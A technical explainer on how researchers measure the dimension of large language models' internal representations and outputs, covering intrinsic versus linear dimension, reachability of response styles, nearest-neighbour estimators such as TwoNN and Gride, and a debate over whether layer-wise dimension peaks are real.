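# Low-dimensional structure in the representations and behaviour of large language models, and how training restricts it

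## What dimension and reachability mean for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, one small piece at a time. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, so its behaviour could in principle vary in about as many ways. Measurements repeatedly suggest that it varies in far fewer. The numbers the network computes internally lie near thin, curved surfaces, a modest number of factors approximates large tables of its output scores, and the characters it can play differ mainly along a handful of directions. Training after the initial phase also narrows what the model tends to write. Researchers describe these findings using dimension, a term from geometry for the number of independent ways in which something varies, and reachability, a term from control theory for the outcomes that permitted inputs can produce in a system.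 Each term covers several quantities that are easy to confuse.

### From a prompt to a response

The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which the layers revise one after another, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state, often called an "activation" or "internal representation". The list's length, the hidden width, is a few thousand in mid-sized models.

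After the last layer, a matrix turns the final token's hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which can contain around 100,000 tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, giving token $z$ with logit $\ell_z$ the probability $e^{\ell_z}/\sum_y e^{\ell_y}$. With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so the probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The user can change the probabilities by dividing the logits by a "temperature". In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 favours the likeliest token more strongly, giving 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

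Training sets the parameters in stages. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model gives high probability to the actual next token across a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the name and then continues with executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, gives only the name and the dates of the two terms.

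That further training goes by the name of post-training, and it has several ingredients:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example prompts paired with responses worth imitating.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons between responses. A separate reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and the language model then shifts towards responses that score well.
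- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but skips the reward model, adjusting the language model directly on preferred and rejected pairs.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the model from every stage of one such pipeline in *Olmo 3*, so we can see what each stage changes. Pretraining ran on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The Think and Instruct versions then went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, while the RL-Zero version went straight from the base model to RLVR. The base and post-trained models are less distinct than their names suggest, because the base model's own training included a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, to which the developers deliberately added instructions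 and worked reasoning.

### Linear and intrinsic dimension

A ring of points has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. Its linear dimension, the number of axes needed to contain it, is two if the ring is flat and higher if it is not. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, make this distinction for recordings from brains and call the linear dimension "embedding dimension". They add that warping the ring raises its linear dimension but leaves its intrinsic dimension at one.

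The gap can be as wide as one likes. The curve

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos k\theta,\ \sin k\theta)$$

has a single variable, $\theta$, but it needs $2k$ axes, because no one of these waves is a weighted sum of the others. With $k = 50$ the linear dimension is 100 and the intrinsic dimension is still one.

Because real data are noisy, researchers usually count only the axes needed to account for some share of the variance. The count depends on the share chosen. For example, in a flat ring with a slight wobble added, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 0.1\cos 2\theta)$, two axes hold 99.5% of the variance, so a cut-off of 99% gives two dimensions and a cut-off of 99.9% gives three.

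Intrinsic and linear dimension differ greatly in language models. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured both on hidden states for sets of 10,000 sentences. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, and the linear dimension was on the order of a thousand.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that hidden states for the days of the week lie around a circle, as do those for the months, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days and months. The circles alone do not show that such a model holds a continuous variable, with Monday evening a little further round than Monday morning.

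Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that reading in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found little support for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the hidden state at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the hidden state halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

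Seven separate points, such as those for the weekdays, strictly have an intrinsic dimension of zero, and it is the curve a researcher draws through them that has dimension one. Separate points may be unusually easy to find for weekdays because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. But every estimate of intrinsic dimension comes from a finite sample, so it depends on an assumption about what lies between the points.

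### Hidden states, outputs and character

Dimension is a property of a particular set. For a language model, that set could be any of at least three, and researchers have reported low dimensions for all of them.

Lee and colleagues measured the cloud of points that a model's hidden states form across many inputs. The model's outputs across many prompts form a table, with one row of logits per prompt. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can reproduce all the others. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) widened this table to include one column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. They call the result the extended logit matrix and found that low-rank matrices approximate it well.

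A model's hidden states also vary with the character it plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. They averaged the hidden states over each role's responses and found the main directions in which these averages differed. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, covered 70% of the variance. Persona space is the space that such directions span.

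Africa and Irving (2026), in *Thousand-dimensional structure*, a research plan for the organisation Resolution, list both the logit result and the persona results as glimpses of low-dimensional structure. They hope to find about a thousand dimensions of behaviour, somewhere between one and a trillion. They suggest, plausibly, that because one fact about a writer predicts many others in pretraining text, a model that predicts this text well learns behaviours in coupled groups. Even if the logit and persona results share this cause, their dimension counts are not interchangeable.

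A language model uses a single matrix to turn its last hidden state into logits. If the final hidden states span $r$ dimensions, the table of next-token logits therefore has rank at most $r$. This rank cannot exceed the hidden width, although the vocabulary is many times larger. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

Intrinsic dimension does not limit the rank of the logits in this way. Hidden states could trace the $2k$-axis curve above, which has an intrinsic dimension of one, and the logits could still have rank $2k$.

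A low rank for next-token logits also does not guarantee a low rank for longer continuations, as Golowich and colleagues show in an appendix. Suppose, for example, that every row of next-token logits is a multiple of one vector $v$, so that the table has rank one. Take two prompts, A and B, and two continuations, x and y. Let the multiple be 1 after Ax and By, and 0 after Ay and Bx. In the extended matrix, the row for A is then $(v, 0)$ and the row for B is $(0, v)$. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is two. With $n$ prompts and $n$ continuations, it can reach $n$. The low rank of the extended matrix is therefore an empirical finding about trained models, not a consequence of the softmax bottleneck.

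Persona space also shows a mismatch. On ordinary chat responses, its components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in hidden states across the three models. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest carries the content and syntax of the response. Their method probably also helps to keep the number of directions low. Every role answered the same 240 questions, so averaging over the answers removes much of the variation between questions before the directions are counted. Having few directions of character also doesn't limit a model to few responses. A model whose personas differed only in formality could still write any number of stories at each level of formality.

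### Possible, likely and reachable responses

What a model "can say" is just as ambiguous. With finite logits, softmax never returns exactly zero, so under ordinary sampling every finite string that the generation rules allow has a nonzero probability, as *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out. For responses of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{1000}$ possible strings, nearly all of them gibberish. Training can hardly remove anything from this set, but it can make a response so improbable that nobody will ever see it, which has the same practical effect.

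If a kind of response has probability $s$, then $n$ independent draws produce it at least once with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. For $s = 0.001$, this probability is about 10% with 100 draws and 95% with 3,000. Conclusions about what a model can do may therefore change with the number of attempts. On a set of hard graph-colouring problems, Wu and colleagues found that an RLVR-trained model solved 96% at the first attempt, while its base model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts per problem, both models solved all of them.

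Likely responses form a much smaller set, but defining it takes some care. Even the most typical 200-word story has a negligible probability, so only kinds of story can be likely. Someone therefore has to sort stories into kinds and choose how probable a kind must be to count as likely.

A response can also be unlikely after a plain request and likely after a better one. Control theorists would call a response reachable if some permitted input, from a given starting context, produces it. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studied this by asking small instruction-tuned models for a story with a stated formality between 0 and 1. It scored the stories with a separate classifier and allowed an error of 0.1, which divides the scale into ten levels. The invented figures below show how the levels that are likely after a plain request can differ from those that some prompt can reach.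 The middle column gives the share of stories at each level when the prompt simply asks for a story, and the right-hand column gives the highest share that any permitted prompt achieves.

| Formality level | Plain request | Best permitted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most casual) | under 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 35% |
| 5 | 6% | 50% |
| 6 | 62% | 71% |
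| 7 | 29% | 66% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 44% |
| 9 | 0.08% | 12% |
| 10 (most formal) | under 0.01% | 0.6% |

All ten levels are possible. With a threshold of 1%, four are likely (levels 5 to 8) and eight are reachable (levels 2 to 9). The model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt specifies no style, as in the plain request. Its steerability is how well it moves to another level on request. Sampling only the plain request would show four levels, even though the model has not lost the other six.

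Reachability still depends on the starting context, because a prompt that works at the start of one conversation may fail in another. The controllable set is the set of outcomes reachable from all, or nearly all, starting contexts. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, no model's controllable set covered the whole formality scale after five turns of feedback alone. When the first prompt also included five examples, the controllable sets of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale, but SmolLM3-3B's still did not.

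### Inputs, readout, resolution and sample size

The experimenter makes four choices before computing any of these numbers. The first is which inputs to use. A dimension computed from sentences about weekdays describes only how the model handles such sentences. For reachability, the inputs include both the permitted prompts and the contexts that precede them. Including five examples in a prompt changed the conclusion about reachability for two models.

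The readout is the method for turning the model's workings into something we can count. For hidden states, choosing a readout means choosing a layer and a token. Lee and colleagues used the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole sentence, whereas Lu and colleagues averaged over every token of the response. The layer also matters. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hidden state steadily round the weekday ring, the model's output changed in steps at layer 2 but much more smoothly at layer 28. For responses, the readout is often another model, whose errors then look like limits of the model being tested. If a classifier never scored a story above 0.9, for example, no model would appear to reach level 10. To guard against this, Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that stories at both ends of the scale exist.

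Resolution includes the cut-offs used for counting. Lu and colleagues counted directions up to 70% of the variance and Lee and colleagues up to 99%, while Jazayeri and Ostojic describe 80% as common in neuroscience, so counts made with these cut-offs are not directly comparable. Lowering the threshold in the table from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of likely levels from four to five and the number of reachable levels from eight to all ten.

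Sample size limits both how many dimensions we can detect and how small a probability we can rule out. After subtracting their mean, $N$ points span at most $N-1$ directions, so the 377 to 463 role vectors that Lu and colleagues analysed could not have revealed a thousand-dimensional persona space. Similarly, an outcome that never appears in $n$ draws could still have a probability of up to about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. If none of a thousand stories is at level 1, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which is the figure in the table's right-hand column.

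If any of these choices changes, the measurement has to be repeated. Cheng and colleagues say that their statistical guarantees do not transfer to new inputs, readouts or starting contexts. Even within a single model, their results depended on the property requested. Gemma3-4B matched requests for a string of a given length almost perfectly, but requests for a given formality poorly.

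## Estimating the dimension of internal representations from nearest neighbours

Researchers infer the intrinsic dimension of hidden states from the distances between points, since the variables that produced the states are unknown. This works because volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius multiplies a disc's area by four and a ball's volume by eight. If points lie evenly on a $d$-dimensional surface, the number within a short distance $r$ of any one of them grows as $r^d$, however many axes the surrounding space has. When $d$ is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so the second-nearest neighbour is barely further away than the nearest. The estimators below use the closeness of these two distances to estimate $d$.

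### From prompts to distances

Researchers usually start by running the model on a set of prompts and recording the last token's hidden state at every layer. This gives one cloud of points per layer, with one point per prompt. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, did this for five base models of about seven billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, stopping wherever the twentieth token fell, and split each 50,000 into five sets of 10,000. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they tried.

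For each point, the researcher then computes the straight-line distance to every other point in the same cloud and keeps the smallest distances. The estimators use ratios of these distances because the unknown density of the points cancels out.

### Three estimators

All three estimators assume that the density is roughly constant within the neighbourhood of each point. Write $T_i$ for the distance from a point to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and take $T_k$ as given. The $k-1$ nearer neighbours then lie evenly inside a ball of radius $T_k$. The chance that any one of them lies within a fraction $u$ of that radius is a ratio of two volumes, $u^d$, so the fraction has probability density $d\,u^{d-1}$. With $u_i = T_i/T_k$, the log-likelihood of $d$ is, up to a constant,

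$$(k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log u_i .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel published in 2004:

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right]^{-1}.$$

This is an estimate at one point, and the overall estimate depends on how we combine the estimates from different points. If the estimates at two points are 10 and 40, their ordinary mean is 25, but averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result gives 16. Maximum likelihood implies the second method if every point shares the same dimension.

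TwoNN is the case $k=2$, pooled over all $N$ points. The ratio $\rho = T_2/T_1$ exceeds a value $x$ with probability $x^{-d}$, so $\log\rho$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The estimate is therefore one over the average:

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\rho_j\right]^{-1}.$$

Suppose that five points each have their nearest neighbour at distance 1, and their second-nearest at distances of about 1.01, 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.13. The logarithms of the ratios are about 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.12. Their mean is 0.05, so TwoNN estimates the dimension as 1/0.05 = 20. A mean of 0.025 would give 40. With 10,000 independent ratios, the sampling error would be about 1%, or 0.2 on an estimate of 20, but the bias can be far larger.

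Two neighbours make a very small neighbourhood, where noise can hide the shape of the surface. Gride, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, therefore compares more distant neighbours, the $n_1$-th and the $n_2$-th. Measured by the volume they enclose, the $n_2-1$ neighbours nearer than the $n_2$-th behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The quantity $(T_{n_1}/T_{n_2})^d$ is the $n_1$-th smallest of them, so it follows a beta distribution. Changing variables to $\mu = T_{n_2}/T_{n_1}$ gives the density

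$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)\;\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. A computer finds the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable. Setting $n_1=1$ and $n_2=2$ recovers TwoNN.

Researchers usually set $n_2 = 2n_1$, which makes the estimate easy to check by hand. A ball that holds twice as many points has twice the volume, so its radius is $2^{1/d}$ times as large. If the 64th neighbour is typically 3.5% further away than the 32nd, the dimension is about $\log 2/\log 1.035$, or 20.

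The choice of neighbours sets the scale of the measurement. Noise inflates the estimate at small scales, while curvature and changes in density can distort it at large ones. Cheng and colleagues estimated the dimension at many scales and chose a scale from a range where the estimate stayed flat, most often using the 32nd and 64th neighbours. Halving or doubling that scale changed their results very little.

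### The rise and fall across layers

In all five models, the estimates were in the tens at most, and they rose and then fell with depth. They were high from around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20, except in OPT, where they were high from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak appeared near the last layer.

Cheng and colleagues link the main peak to linguistic processing. They trained small classifiers to read properties of a sentence from the hidden state at each layer. Around the start of the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering surface properties, such as sentence length or which of 1,000 words the sentence contained. Classifiers that had to spot two swapped tokens, two clauses in the wrong order or a random word in place of a sensible one came close to their best accuracy within the peak. In OPT, the peak came about ten layers later than in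 the other models, and these changes also came later. Layers within the peak were also the first to work well for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of comments.

The peak depended on both the text and the training. Shuffling the tokens of each text collection before cutting it into sequences kept the estimates low at every layer. Untrained models showed no peak, and across Pythia checkpoints the peak grew as training went on.

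They also compared the peak with surprisal, the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. An earlier peak was associated with lower surprisal, meaning better predictions (rank correlation 0.65, $p=0.01$). A higher peak was only weakly associated with lower surprisal (−0.46, $p=0.09$). Both correlations use 15 combinations of model and text collection, but these come from only five models, so the observations are not independent and the $p$-values are probably too low. The classifier results are also correlational. They did not test whether removing the high-dimensional phase would also remove the model's ability to process syntax.

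Smaller models have the same profile. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026), TwoNN estimates peaked between 19.2 and 22.1 in six models with hidden widths from 768 to 2,048. MLE estimates peaked higher, between 23.1 and 29.8. Mabrok used the hidden states of every token in each passage, about 1,800 per layer, so the points are a different kind from those used by Cheng and colleagues. The close agreement between models may be partly due to the estimator, which underestimates high dimensions when the sample is this small.

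### Decisions and uncertainty

A narrower set of prompts can give a lower dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimated the dimension of representations in 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions, using the last token, where the model predicts the answer letter. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, for hidden widths of 768 to 4,096. The paper measured both the hidden state and the update that each layer's feed-forward block adds to it. Across the layers, the dimension of the updates clearly rose and then fell, while that of the hidden state changed more smoothly.

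Joshi and colleagues also applied the model's final matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, to find where the correct answer's letter first ranked highest. On science and maths questions from the MMLU benchmark, the sharpest rise in accuracy always followed the peak in dimension. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the dimension at the last layer. These findings are consistent with the model gathering information and then compressing it into a decision, though the researchers call the evidence correlational. The dimension at the last layer was a poor guide to accuracy, since the correlation between the two disappeared among the models that beat the baseline.

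These estimates describe how the hidden state at one token varies between questions. All the prompts in a set share a template and end just before an answer letter, so the experimenter has already removed most of the ways in which their last hidden states could differ. The computation that produced each hidden state could involve many more variables that stay constant across the set or appear only at earlier tokens. Even the lowest values in this range therefore do not support the claim that a model reasons with fewer than ten variables. An estimate of 5 from a finite sample is also closer to a lower bound than to a count, for reasons explained below.

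*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) compared the tokens within a single prompt rather than comparing many prompts. Each of the 2,244 prompts gave a separate cloud of 1,024 points per layer. In all four models tested, prompts with a higher dimension had higher average surprisal, and the correlation appeared from the early layers onwards.

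Part of the explanation lies in the model's last step, from final hidden states to logits. In Llama 3 8B, the logarithms of the dimensions of the final hidden states and the logits had a correlation of 0.98. The dimension of the logits had a correlation of 0.6 with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread across tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues can derive a link between dimension and entropy only in a toy case, which real logits need not match. If every probability distribution over $D$ tokens is equally likely, the expected entropy is close to $\log D - 0.42$, so it rises with $D$.

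A higher dimension is therefore associated with worse prediction here, whereas Cheng and colleagues found a weak association with better prediction. Shuffling also has opposite effects, lowering the dimension of last tokens across prompts but raising that of tokens within one prompt. These results are compatible because they describe different clouds of points. The tokens of a coherent passage share a topic, which keeps them close to a few directions, and shuffling destroys that coherence. Last tokens from thousands of unrelated passages share no topic, but their contexts vary widely, and shuffling turns those contexts into much the same noise.

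The estimated dimension can still help identify malicious prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to do this using the dimension of each prompt's representations at each layer of Llama 3 8B. On three datasets of prompts between 500 and 1,000 tokens long, the classifier was right 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 53% to 80% for the safety model Llama Guard 3. On prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, which give the estimator fewer points, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 60% and 89%. In one dataset the harmless prompts came from a general text collection, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish sources of text as well as intentions.

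### The Lipschitz objection

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rise across layers cannot be a rise in dimension at all. Their argument starts from the quantity that all three estimators target. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability that a random point falls within a distance $r$ of $x$. On a smooth $d$-dimensional surface this probability shrinks as $r^d$, so the limit is $d$.

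A function $f$ is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor $L$. Everything within $r$ of $x$ then lands within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$ holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Suppose the dimension is $a$ before the layer and $b$ after it. Ignoring constants, $(Lr)^b \ge r^a$, or $L^b \ge r^{a-b}$. If $b$ were larger than $a$, $r^{a-b}$ would grow without limit as $r$ shrank, while $L^b$ stayed fixed. So $b$ cannot exceed $a$.

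The usual parts of a neural network, including matrix multiplication, activation functions, softmax and normalisation, are Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. A Lipschitz function cannot raise the dimension of its input, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer. Yet Schulte and Rügamer found the familiar early rise in estimated dimension in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. Researchers had long known that the estimators underestimate high dimensions, but had argued that comparisons between layers would still hold. That argument fails wherever this Lipschitz result applies, because the estimates rise while the true dimension stays the same or falls.

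Self-attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens in a language model, is an exception discussed in the paper. It multiplies its inputs together, so the amount of stretching can grow with their size, and no single $L$ works for all possible inputs. Some $L$ does work on any bounded set of inputs, so the argument still holds there. This seems enough in practice, since a fixed model with a limit on prompt length has only finitely many possible prompts.

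Using only the last token creates a more serious gap. The theorem compares a set of points with its image under a function, but the last token's hidden state at one layer is not a function of its hidden state at the layer before, because attention also brings in the earlier tokens. If 10,000 different prompts all end in "the", and the model adds no position information to its embeddings, the last token starts from the same vector in every prompt, so the cloud is a single point. After one layer of attention the cloud has spread out, even though the Lipschitz bound still holds for every layer. The theorem does apply to the hidden states of the whole prompt, so the dimension of the last-token cloud cannot exceed the dimension of that much larger object. But this does not rule out a rise in dimension from one last-token cloud to the next, which is what Cheng and colleagues measured.

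Schulte and Rügamer have a second argument that closes this gap. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many prompts, and each prompt produces one hidden state per token and layer. A countable set of points has dimension zero. The true dimension of a language model's representations, in the strict sense, is therefore zero at every layer, for last tokens and all others, and every positive estimate is wrong. This argument is correct, but it makes the strict definition useless here, because the dimension is zero for every model, trained or not.

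A more practical problem is that TwoNN and the MLE both underestimated the dimension in their simulations, which used 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension. The error grew with the true dimension, because the nearest neighbours are farther away in higher dimensions. The nearest of $N$ points to the centre of a ball of radius one is roughly $N^{-1/d}$ away. For 5,000 points this distance is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten and 0.84 in fifty. In fifty dimensions the neighbourhood reaches most of the way to the edge, so the assumption of constant density fails for most points. More data hardly helps there, since halving the distance takes $2^{50}$ times as many points.

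If the curves do not show dimension, something else must produce them. Schulte and Rügamer rule out the width of the layers, which is constant, and the average angle between hidden states, which hardly changes. But the distances between hidden states do change. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards one and raises the estimated dimension. If the first two neighbours lie at distances of 10 and 10.5, the estimate is about 20. Adding 10 to both distances raises it to about 40.

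The hidden states also grow longer with depth, which the paper considers the likely reason for the growing distances. Expansion alone cannot explain the estimates, because multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves all the ratios unchanged. The expansion has to be uneven. The paper therefore examines how the variance is divided among directions, using the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share along the $i$-th principal direction. This entropy, which is closely related to effective rank, is high when many directions have a substantial share. It rose and fell across layers much as the estimated dimension did, in both image and language models. The paper suggests interpreting the dimension profiles as a description of how variance spreads over linear directions.

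That explanation is plausible for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't account for the size of the estimates, since Lee and colleagues found that linear dimension can be a hundred times larger than estimated intrinsic dimension. Entropy also depends on the entire cloud, while the estimators use only neighbours, so entropy and estimated dimension could diverge on other data.

### Dimension at a finite scale

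The best reply to the objection is that the limit is unnecessary. An estimate describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance over the range of distances in the sample, and a Lipschitz layer can raise or lower that rate. Cheng and colleagues had already said that the dimension of almost any real dataset depends on the scale.

A folded thread shows how the estimated dimension can rise while the true dimension stays the same. If we stretch a line of length one to a thousand times its length and fold it back and forth to cover a square of side one, with the rows a thousandth apart, the function is Lipschitz with $L$ of about 1,000, and the true dimension is one before and after. If we then draw 1,000 random points from the folded thread, their nearest neighbours are typically about 0.016 away, many rows over, so TwoNN returns roughly two. We would need a few million points for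 the nearest neighbours to usually lie on the same row and the estimate to drop to about one. The rise from one to two is real but doesn't contradict the theorem, because they concern different scales. For most purposes, a square also describes such an object better than a line does.

The reply has a cost, because a number that depends on scale needs a scale attached, and different scales may measure different things. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that this happens with words. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at a noun. The number of different final nouns ranged from one, repeated 10,000 times in different contexts, to 10,000 that each appeared once. They applied Gride at six scales to eight models. (They label a scale by its farther neighbour, so their 64 is the same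 as the 32 of Cheng and colleagues.)

Hidden states for the same word tend to lie close together, so the result depends on whether the neighbourhood is larger than a word's own cluster. An estimate might use the 64th and 128th neighbours, for example. With 25 nouns and 400 passages for each, both neighbours normally share the original passage's noun, and the estimate measures how one word varies with context. With 1,000 nouns and only ten passages for each, both neighbours must belong to other nouns, and the estimate measures how the vocabulary is laid out. With 100 nouns, the 64th neighbour can share the original noun but the 128th cannot, so the ratio of their distances spans the gap between clusters. In general, the estimate stops measuring only variation within a word when the number of nouns reaches $N/k$, where $N$ is the total number of passages and $k$ is the rank of the farther neighbour.

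This formula has no adjustable parameters and predicted the change at every scale in all eight models. The effect also reversed direction there. Sets with fewer nouns had higher dimensions within clusters, but between clusters the dimension rose with the number of nouns, up to a ceiling.

The choice of words sampled can reverse a comparison of estimated dimensions. In ordinary text, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension. The original difference may therefore not reflect richer meaning in nouns.

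The work supports the finite-scale reply because the peak in the middle layers appeared at all six scales, from the 8th and 16th neighbours up to the 256th and 512th, both within and between word clusters. The peak is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the estimator's settings. But Osman and colleagues do not answer the Lipschitz argument, and their results are equally compatible with the idea that the peak reflects how variance is spread over linear directions.

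They also found a sharp second peak in the late layers, but only in sets at the transition between the two regimes. In these sets, hidden states for the same word drift apart near the end of the network, and the mixture of neighbours changes. They regard the second peak as an artefact. The smaller late peaks that Cheng and colleagues saw might have a similar origin, although nobody has tested this. Ordinary text does mix the two regimes. "The" is roughly one English word in twenty, so about 500 of 10,000 random passages will end in it, enough to fill a neighbourhood of 64, while most nouns will end only one or two.

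The rise and fall is a real and repeatable feature of the geometry, but calling it "dimension" is defensible only if the scale, sample and set of inputs are specified. The value at the peak is much less certain than the shape of the curve. These results do not show that a model's hidden states lie on a smooth surface with twenty coordinates.

### Checks for a careful report

A report should state which neighbours it compared and show the estimate over a wide range of scales. If the estimate doesn't level off over some range, the report can't give a single dimension. For text, the report should also show what share of each point's neighbours come from text ending in the same word as the point's own text, since this shows whether the estimate describes contexts or vocabulary. A comparison between two kinds of text should use the same number of distinct final words for both, and the same number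 of examples of each word.

The effect of sample size is hard to test because halving the number of prompts also changes the scale, by moving the neighbours at each rank further away. The researcher can keep the scale about the same by halving the neighbour ranks too, since the 16th and 32nd neighbours among 5,000 points cover about the same region as the 32nd and 64th among 10,000. If the estimates still disagree, the sample is too small for the method. Running the estimator on the same number of synthetic points of known dimension gives an idea of how much it might underestimate the dimension.

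Shuffling the words of a text keeps their frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. If shuffling does not change the estimated dimension, the estimate probably reflects vocabulary alone. The researcher should predict the direction of the change in advance, because shuffling has opposite effects on estimates from the last tokens of many prompts and estimates from all the tokens within one prompt.

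An untrained model with the same architecture shows how much of the profile exists before any learning. Both controls need to use the same scale as the main result. Cheng and colleagues chose a flat stretch separately for each condition. For Llama 3 on novels, they used the 32nd and 64th neighbours for normal text but the 128th and 256th for shuffled text. For Pythia on Wikipedia, they used the 4th and 8th neighbours early in training and the 32nd and 64th later. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but the change of scale could account for part of the difference between two such curves, so a report should also plot them at matching scales.

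## Measuring how many directions representations use as training proceeds

Nearest-neighbour estimates describe small regions of a cloud of hidden states. Researchers can also describe the whole cloud by measuring how its variance is divided among directions. This takes one matrix calculation per checkpoint, so they can repeat the measurement throughout a training run.

### Covariance spectra and effective rank

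Subtracting the average from each of $M$ hidden states and stacking the results as rows gives a matrix $F$, whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma = F^\top F/M$. The hidden states vary most along the first eigenvector of $\Sigma$, and each later eigenvector is the direction of largest variance perpendicular to the earlier ones. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th eigenvector, and $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$ is its share of the total. The list of eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum.

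Two formulas turn these shares into an effective number of directions:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad \text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

RankMe is the entropy-based version of effective rank. If $k$ directions have equal shares and the others have none, the participation ratio and RankMe both equal $k$. If four directions have shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the squares add up to 0.344, so the participation ratio is about 2.9. The entropy is 1.21, so RankMe is about 3.4.

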